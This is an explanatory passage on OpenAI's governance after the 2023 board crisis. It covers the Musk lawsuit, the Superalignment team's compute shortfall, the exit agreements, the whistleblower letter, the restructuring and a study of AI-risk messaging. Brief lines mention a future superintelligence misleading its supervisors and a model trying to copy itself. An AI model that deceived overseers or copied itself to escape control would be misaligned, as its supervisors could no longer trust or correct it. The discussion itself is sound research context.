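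The directors' own conduct also helps explain why so few people believed them. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". The directors gave staff and investors an accusation without an example, then appointed a second interim chief executive within three days. If they had been ready to describe even one incident, employees could have weighed it against Altman's account.

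### Musk v. Altman

These witnesses were testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit mission to which he had donated about $44 million, and that Microsoft had helped. He first sued in February 2024, dropped that case, and brought another in federal court in August. He wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, Altman and Brockman to leave its board, and around $130 billion to go to its foundation, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Twelve former employees filed a brief in April 2025 arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. It included a description of Altman as "a person of low integrity", referring to the exit agreements OpenAI had made departing staff sign.

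Musk's lawyers used the firing to argue that Altman could not be trusted. There was little decisive documentary evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". When Molo asked what Stuart Russell, an expert witness, could discuss, she ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the case.

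Musk's own actions fit poorly with his defense of the nonprofit mission. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself or merging it into his car company, Tesla. Altman testified that Musk had wanted his children to inherit that control. In February 2025 a group led by Musk's company xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI argued that he was suing to harm a competitor. Campbell, though critical of OpenAI, told the jury that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse.

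The nine jurors sided with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, finding that Musk had filed his claims after the legal time limit. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The time limit was enough to end the case, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to his board in 2023. Neither his supporters nor his critics can fairly claim that the court proved them right. The lawsuit helped people understand the firing mainly because it made witnesses answer, under oath, questions that most of them had avoided for years.

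### Blame for effective altruism

In November 2023, before any of this testimony, people had to guess at the directors' motives. Effective altruism was easy to blame because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, of fraud only two weeks before the firing. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote that the directors had made a religion of effective altruism and that misapplying it could have delayed the benefits of AI. Accelerationists cited the episode as proof that people who feared AI should not have power over the companies building it.

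Scott Alexander responded later that month with a defense of effective altruism as a whole. He complained that the left saw effective altruists as heartless capitalists while Silicon Valley saw them as authoritarians who wanted to regulate everything. He estimated that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly through cheap measures such as malaria nets. This was a good reply to people who judged the movement only by Bankman-Fried and two OpenAI directors, but it did not address whether effective altruists should be on the boards of AI companies.

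The crisis left people who had hoped to make AI safer from inside a company asking whether that strategy could ever have worked. Open Philanthropy had accepted a board seat in 2017 because it expected to influence OpenAI's decisions. In 2023 the directors used their greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, and within a week the company had replaced most of them. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, said the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary arrangements were and that the world should not rely on them. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once thought OpenAI's structure might let it govern itself, but no longer believed that self-regulation could withstand the pressure of profit. They called for governments to step in.

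The directors had prepared badly and had not won over any senior executive who would support them in public. A better-prepared board might have done better, so their experience doesn't show that every such board must fail. But Microsoft's offer to hire the entire staff would have been a problem for any board, even one that had gathered its evidence carefully.

Views of Altman in the safety community hardened as more of the evidence came out. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, reproduces a comment on Sutskever's deposition from someone tired of hearing that Altman behaved like any other chief executive. The commenter wanted people to "demand better of the guy who thinks he's building the machine god". This is a reasonable standard for anyone who accepts what OpenAI says about the importance of its work. An ordinary company can often survive a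 chief executive who is not fully honest, because customers and regulators have other ways to find out what it is doing, but in 2023 hardly anyone outside OpenAI could check what its next model was capable of.

### What present-harm critics saw

Critics concerned with present harms had little reason to support either side. In December 2023 Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in MIT Technology Review that the affair had shown how much the AI industry depended on a few giant companies. OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers to train and run its models, and Microsoft had come out of the crisis in a strong position, having been promised a nonvoting observer's seat on the board. The three writers wanted governments to address this concentration of power. A more cautious board or a more honest chief executive would not have changed it.

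Zilis later gave this reading some support from inside the company. She testified that Nadella had described Microsoft during the crisis as being "below them, above them, around them", and that she had found this terrifying.

Others objected to the new board. The deal had removed both women and left three white men in charge. One of them, Summers, had suggested while president of Harvard that innate differences might help explain why fewer women reached the top in science. Timnit Gebru told Wired that she would not want a seat. OpenAI added three women to the board in March 2024, when Altman also rejoined it.

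The dispute also fitted Gebru and Émile Torres's view that people who fear AGI and people who want it quickly belong to the same ideological family. The directors and staff fought over who should lead OpenAI toward AGI, but both assumed that someone should. Neither the board's announcement nor the employees' letter mentioned the Kenyan workers who had labeled abusive text for ChatGPT, or the writers and artists whose work had been used to train it. These groups had no vote on the board and could not put pressure on it, as the employees did, by threatening to move to Microsoft.

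## Staff departures and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 and 2025

After Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, staff who distrusted him could no longer expect the board to restrain him. Over the next year, many of OpenAI's safety researchers left, and one of them risked losing most of his family's wealth so that he would be free to say why. When OpenAI then proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company, former employees opposed the proposal, as did California foundations and labor groups whose main concern was not superintelligence.

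### The Superalignment team and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. The training method behind ChatGPT depends on people judging a model's answers, but engineers couldn't judge whether a model's design for a power grid was safe if they couldn't understand it. The team hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years by building an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then running it with vast computing power to work on the harder cases.

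In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, the team imitated this situation with existing models. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, and many of those answers were wrong. GPT-4 still did considerably better than the weaker model, though not as well as it would have with correct answers. This is mildly encouraging for people who may one day have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. However, a superintelligence might have a reason to mislead its supervisors, which GPT-4 did not have in this experiment.

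OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly from specialized chips. The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, though it was easy to hear the promise as a fifth of everything OpenAI had or would have. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25% of the total by July 2027. OpenAI also promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

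OpenAI also gave no schedule for providing the computing power it had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team as saying that nobody ever told it how to count the 20%. The team might get 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests, so the team had to drop its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

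The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, which left Sutskever without influence. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, OpenAI was already giving the team too little when one of the company's most powerful executives was running it, and the board crisis explains little of the problem.

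Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A defender of the company could say that it still had three years to keep its promise and that other teams' alignment work should count toward it.

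Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted to rely more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in moving safety researchers into the wider research group, but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Researchers who work beside the people training the next model may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, but they also answer to managers whose main job is to finish the model.

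OpenAI later broke up two more teams with similar purposes. In October 2024, it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI also broke up a seven-person team it had created in September 2024 to promote its mission. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

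### Why people left, and why some stayed

Leike gave the bluntest reasons for leaving. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

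Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Hetzner (2024) reported that Sutskever endorsed Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati by name, and inferred that he was not leaving over safety. Sutskever's memo to the board and his later testimony give reason to doubt that the farewell reflected his real views. People leaving OpenAI in May 2024 also had a financial reason to be polite.

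Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit OpenAI in April. On his LessWrong profile, he gives his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". That August he told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He didn't think those who left had planned it together. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He complained that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a chilling effect, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published.

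The count is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on which jobs he considered AGI safety. His explanation for the departures has weaker support. He told Goldman he could not speak for everyone, but suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. At least one person on Goldman's list had given a different reason. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 because he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. His choice of Anthropic may suggest that he had other reasons, but that is an inference.

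Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he gives three reasons. He wanted time and freedom to publish on subjects that OpenAI's review process made difficult. He wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when advising on policy. And he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. Some readers took the last reason as a tactful way of saying that nobody had listened.

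Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. Critics often quoted this sentence but less often included what followed, where he said that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters. He still thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should, especially on safety and security, because so much depended on the company's culture in the absence of regulation that he wanted careful people there. He also wrote that it had been "very sad" to watch people in the field divide over which risks to put first, and that people could care about more than one.

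Others who left later that year gave more specific reasons. Rosie Campbell wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the AGI Readiness team, she no longer saw a place for her kind of policy research at OpenAI. Richard Ngo, who had also worked on governance, said that untrustworthy leaders were a significant factor in his leaving but bad safety policies were not.

Steven Adler, who had spent years at OpenAI and led safety work on product launches, said in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that competition pushed the whole industry to speed up, because even a company that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals willing to cut corners to catch up.

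Many safety researchers stayed. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, some on other teams where they could continue similar projects. He did not regret joining and thought he had probably made a positive difference, though he wished he had left sooner. Researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought concern about AGI safety was overblown, so the departures were no great loss to them.

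The staff departures may have mattered more to critics focused on present harms than those critics realized. Goldman points out that people hired to work on the risks of future AGI had developed some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from using racist language or writing malware. Losing those people could also make OpenAI's existing products less safe.

### How the exit agreements worked

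Kokotajlo could speak freely in 2024 because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Employees at OpenAI received much of their pay in units, a form of equity that vests, or becomes theirs, after they have worked at the company for a certain time. At most companies vested equity belongs to the employee whatever happens next. OpenAI had arranged things differently:

1. A departing employee received a letter stating that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units.
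2. The release contained a promise never to criticize OpenAI, for life, and a promise not to reveal that the agreement existed.
3. Someone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose the units.
4. OpenAI was a private company, so former employees could usually sell units only in sales that OpenAI organized. It could threaten to leave them out.

The fourth lever mattered most to anyone who doubted that the third was legal, because units they couldn't sell were worth little in practice. OpenAI also gave some people only seven days to sign, although its own documents allowed 60, and its staff resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.

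The arrangement stayed hidden for years because the secrecy clause barred anyone who had signed from warning others. Kokotajlo believed that refusing to sign would cost him at least 85% of his family's net worth. Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms in May 2024, the same week that Leike resigned. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes his reply. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

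Piper then obtained company documents that made this hard to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that used former employees' equity as leverage against them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019 but said the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. In a reply reproduced by the blogger Hasnain, Piper said Kwon's signature was on a letter spelling out the 60-day rule.

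Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but the clause concerned the most valuable thing many employees owned and had been in force for five years. On the documents alone, the most charitable reading is that he approved a threat against his own staff without finding out what it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, later swore in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

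OpenAI backed down on May 23. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), it wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

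The exception mattered because senior people were the most likely to have negotiated mutual promises, and they probably knew the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, noted how few people had publicly confirmed that they were free. Its title refers to an old way around secrecy orders, in which people publish a statement that they are not under a gag, and readers can infer that they are if the statement disappears. By August OpenAI was making a broader claim, and a spokesperson told the Press Herald (2024) that the company had voided the provisions in May "for all current and former employees".

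A separate legal question was whether OpenAI had stopped people from talking to the government. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report securities violations. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime opponent of such agreements, wrote to Altman about the complaint because he feared the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

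A week later two Democrats, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), asked what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI had told other senators that it had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024 and that its handbook now allowed staff to report concerns to any government agency. The two Democrats asked how many reports had reached the board, and which document would prevail if the handbook contradicted an employee's contract.

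The agreements also gave many of the best-informed witnesses a financial reason to stay quiet in November 2023, when the directors were trying to make their case against Altman. Former employees who supported the directors' complaints would have risked losing their units. Nobody can say whether their support would have saved the board.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, who had written the fullest defense of the company in 2022, signed under his own name, as did Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team.

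They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was not illegal, because no law covered it yet. They asked the leading AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
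- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organization;
- to let current and former staff voice such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. A company could fairly worry that an employee who misjudges a danger might publish something that helps others copy the model. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders partly addressed this by separating trade secrets, which would help someone build a rival system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A memo showing that managers had skipped a safety test would fall in the second group. Cases where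 the danger lies in how the model works are harder, because the two groups overlap.

OpenAI's hotline met part of the second request, but it was internal, and the signers wanted a process that did not require them to trust the company.

The signers described the dangers of AI as running from "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to human extinction. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future". Under either definition, a worker who found that a model marked down women's applications would have the same right to speak as one who found that it had tried to copy itself. Most of the named signers came from the safety community, but their requests would have equally helped critics focused on present harms, such as Timnit Gebru, whose 2020 dispute with Google was about what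 an employee could publish.

Kokotajlo and Saunders later supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have put safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it. The two men wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith", and Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had betrayed a 2022 plan under which voluntary commitments were supposed to become a template for law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

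### What effective altruists did about OpenAI

The departures put effective altruists in an awkward position because their movement had helped fund OpenAI and had supplied board members and staff. In a later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, a user argued that OpenAI could no longer be seen as a safety organization and that silence made the movement look hypocritical. The user suggested responses such as public statements from leading figures and organizations, or a petition signed by members.

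One commenter replied that many effective altruists had already denounced OpenAI, and called its founding "a strong candidate for the worst thing to happen in history". Another, who thought AGI very unlikely to arrive before 2035 and would not have signed a petition, still believed most people in the movement who feared AGI had a low opinion of the company. The movement has no organization that usually takes positions on its members' behalf, which explains the lack of an official statement but not why its largest organizations said so little separately.

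The same commenter suspected that effective altruists would be slower to criticize Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), worked at Anthropic by then, and Dustin Moskovitz was an investor in it. People whose friends had left OpenAI no longer had much to lose by denouncing it.

One forum commenter argued that effective altruists had confused the public by being too eager for jobs in AI companies and too anxious not to upset their leaders. People reasonably wondered, the commenter said, why those who warned that AI might kill everyone were helping to build it. The commenter wanted a more confrontational and political movement that would attach a moral stigma to AI development. In 2021, the best argument against attacking OpenAI had been that its goodwill was valuable. By the summer of 2024, the board members were gone, the alignment team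 had dissolved, and much less goodwill remained.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, called on the career service 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that the exit agreements and the broken promise on computing power showed that the company was not trustworthy, and that the listings made it look respectable and steered inexperienced people toward it.

Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. 80,000 Hours had stopped advertising OpenAI jobs that were only loosely related to safety, but Barnes kept the listings for information security and direct safety work. He did not see a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He reasoned that even a reckless company would want to stop thieves from stealing its models, and that the world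 would be safer if it succeeded. He also thought safety researchers could still do important work at OpenAI, even with little political power. The listings carried a link to advice on the risks of working for an AI company.

His argument about security is hard to fault, since nobody in the safety community wants criminals to have a copy of OpenAI's best model. His argument about safety research is weaker, because members of the Superalignment team had exactly this kind of job and could not get the chips they needed to do it. Brundage would have sided with Barnes, but Kokotajlo's regret at not having left sooner supports the opposite view.

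### The plan to end nonprofit control

While its safety staff were leaving, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors who could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would run the whole business. The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares in exchange, and spend its wealth on charity in fields such as health care, education and science.

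OpenAI argued that building AGI would cost far more than its founders had imagined, that investors providing that much money wanted conventional equity, and that the nonprofit would become one of the best-funded charities in history. It pointed out that Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were also public benefit corporations. The comparison was fair but limited, because neither rival had begun as a charity that promised donors and staff it would control the business.

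The cap on investors' returns was also valuable to the nonprofit. Under the 2019 rules, someone who had invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The cap would matter little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI said it might, most of the wealth could be above the caps. With ordinary shares, that wealth would go to the shareholders.

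OpenAI could restructure only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, did not block the plan. Both are responsible for making sure that charities' assets serve their charitable purposes, so opponents of the plan addressed most of their arguments to the two officials.

### Two coalitions

The first coalition to organize, EyesOnOpenAI, consisted mostly of California foundations, community groups and labor organizations. It was led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, which works on Latino economic opportunity. In April 2025 more than 50 organizations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate and protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Because OpenAI had grown for years as a tax-exempt charity, they thought the public was entitled to the full value of what it had created, and that a foundation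 independent of the company should hold it. California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when it made Blue Cross of California put more than $3 billion into new health foundations as it became a for-profit insurer.

Later that month, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers published "Not For Private Gain", a letter to both attorneys general. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart signed it. The signatories argued that the nonprofit's most important asset was control over how OpenAI developed AGI, and that no payment could make up for losing it. Without that control, even a charity with $100 billion could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. They listed safeguards that the plan would weaken or remove, including the caps on profit, the directors' legal duty to put the mission first, and the 2018 promise to stop competing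 with a safer project close to AGI.

The twelve former employees who had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that month made the related point that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to persuade people to join.

Both coalitions wanted the attorneys general to stop the plan and insist on a nonprofit board independent of Altman and the investors, and they could make this demand without accepting each other's view of AI. The safety advocates wanted directors willing to halt a model, while the civic and labor groups wanted directors who would use the charity's wealth for people the company was likely to affect, such as workers whose jobs it might automate.

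Their aims could still conflict. A foundation that wants to be a safe, independent source of grants should sell most of its OpenAI shares and invest elsewhere. But if it also wants to control OpenAI, it has to remain tied to the company, and its grants then depend on the company's success. The original plan was closer to creating an independent grantmaker, so a fair price and a better board might have satisfied some of the civic groups, but would not have satisfied the former employees.

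On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The attorneys general had the legal power, so their doubts probably mattered most, but the coalitions had given them arguments and made it politically harder to approve the plan without scrutiny. The "Not For Private Gain" organizers were not satisfied, because OpenAI had not said what control would mean. A nonprofit that can appoint directors but has no information, staff or independent members has no real control.

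In June two watchdog groups published the OpenAI Files, a collection of documented complaints about the company's leadership, safety record, conflicts of interest and restructuring. The Midas Project monitors AI companies' safety promises, and the Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the power of large technology firms. The groups relied mainly on earlier reporting. Fortune (2025) picked out Karen Hao's reports that Sutskever had said Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI" and that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

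A collection like this adds little new evidence and shouldn't be counted as a separate source, but it did put the complaints of both kinds of critic in one place, including those about Altman's outside investments. Warren and Trahan had noted that when OpenAI agreed to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose 10.5% and Altman's stake gained $69 million. A safety researcher might fear that such interests would lead Altman to release products too soon, while someone worried about concentrated wealth could object even if every product were safe.

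### The subpoenas

By the autumn of 2025, as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that had helped organize "Not For Private Gain". A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home one evening in August.

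OpenAI had some grounds for asking questions. Musk was suing to stop the restructuring while running a competitor, and Meta, another competitor, had also asked Bonta to block it. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and the Future of Life Institute had previously taken money from him. Kwon argued that subpoenas are routine in lawsuits and that it was reasonable to find out whether Musk was funding or directing groups that had suddenly taken his side.

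But OpenAI asked for much more than evidence of Musk's money. Calvin said it wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency law unrelated to the lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said it wanted information on everyone he had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees. Both denied that Musk funded them. Answering a demand like this can take a large part of a small nonprofit's budget. Former employees who were once bound by a non-disparagement agreement also have good reason to be nervous about being named in the response.

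Achiam, still head of OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticized the company. He wrote that he might be risking his whole career by saying so, but "this doesn't seem great". He kept his job, which counts a little in OpenAI's favor, but the company's reputation was such that its own head of mission alignment thought he might lose it.

### What the attorneys general required

In September 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of users who had talked at length with ChatGPT, and said the company's safeguards had not worked. Their review of OpenAI's corporate structure now also covered harm to users, whereas safety advocates wanted to preserve that structure mainly for when the company built AGI.

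On October 28, 2025, both officials announced that they would not oppose a revised restructuring. OpenAI had agreed to several conditions:

- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
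- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must also be someone who does not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and would stay in California.

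The first condition removes the directors' usual freedom to weigh purpose against profit in safety decisions. The second lets a committee with a duty to the mission stop a release, which is much of what the former employees had asked for. But everyone on the committee except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly everyone who would have to block a valuable product was also responsible for selling it. The attorneys general can enforce the terms, but members of the public mostly cannot, even if they are harmed by a model that the committee let through.

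The final deal did not restore the caps on investors' profits. Zvi Mowshowitz called it potentially the largest theft in human history, because he thought the nonprofit had been entitled to most of the profits if OpenAI became very successful and had settled for about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI would answer that investors would not have paid for the computers without the change, so there might have been no such profits to share. Both claims depend on how much money OpenAI would have made under its old structure.

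The civic groups had wanted a charity that was independent of the company and rich enough to make a difference. The OpenAI Foundation is rich, and it promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but set no firm timetable. Its grants in 2025, nearly all to community nonprofits, came to about 0.03% of the value of the shares it holds.

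## Do warnings about the future crowd out concern about the present?

Civic groups and AI safety researchers fought OpenAI's restructuring at the same time and wanted some of the same things, so concern about future harms can clearly coexist with concern about present ones. Warnings about extinction may still tend to draw attention and money away from people AI is already harming. The best experiments so far suggest that reading such warnings doesn't make ordinary people care less about present harms. There is much less evidence about the effect on laws and grants, where it is more plausible that the warnings distract from present harms.

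### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 different people online for three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they couldn't choose them after seeing the results.

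One group in each experiment read five news headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that each group's headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

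Participants then rated what AI might do. The distraction test relies on three of these ratings:

- *capability*, or how far AI can cause a given problem;
- *likelihood*, or how probable the problem is within ten years;
- *impact*, or how much it would matter if it happened.

The February experiment measured capability, the May experiment measured likelihood and impact, and the June experiment measured all three.

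The extinction headlines did affect readers. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument were right about individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
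|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will fall below that threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

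Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the February one is clearly larger than chance would explain. People who had just read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause ordinary harm too. The exception is the May result for impact, a decrease that fits the distraction argument and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment found no such drop, and it deserves more weight because more people answered the same question and each rated every statement instead of one per category.

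In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because the catastrophes included human extinction. Many participants were probably expressing general unease rather than comparing the size of the losses.

The result pleased people on the safety side. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that Hoes checked the claim and "the claim simply is not true". The post also notes that Hoes had described the extinction scenario on Twitter as "sci-fi doom". She seems to have had little sympathy for the safety community's fears, so she probably didn't want this result. Hoes was more careful than the post in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically"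 come at the expense of present problems.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also tested how 1,063 people responded to different warnings about AI in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. This makes it less likely that extinction warnings have captured the public's concern. It also gives safety advocates a practical reason to talk about harms that people already recognize.

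### What a headline experiment leaves out

Participants in the Zurich experiments read for a few minutes and answered questions straight afterward, so the experiments couldn't test the effects of repeated exposure over time. Someone who has seen extinction stories every week for three years may react differently, perhaps by growing numb to all warnings about AI.

Participants also never had to choose between the risks. They could rate bias, job losses and extinction nine out of ten each, but a foundation has to divide limited money among causes. A better test of priorities would ask people to split a fixed budget between auditing hiring software and researching how to control advanced AI, then see whether headlines about extinction changed the split.

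A comparison with people who read nothing also misses the effect of one story replacing another. If editors make room for a story about extinction by dropping one about biased software, readers lose what they would have learned about bias, even if the extinction story does not change their minds about anything. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, and find out how often editors swap one for the other.

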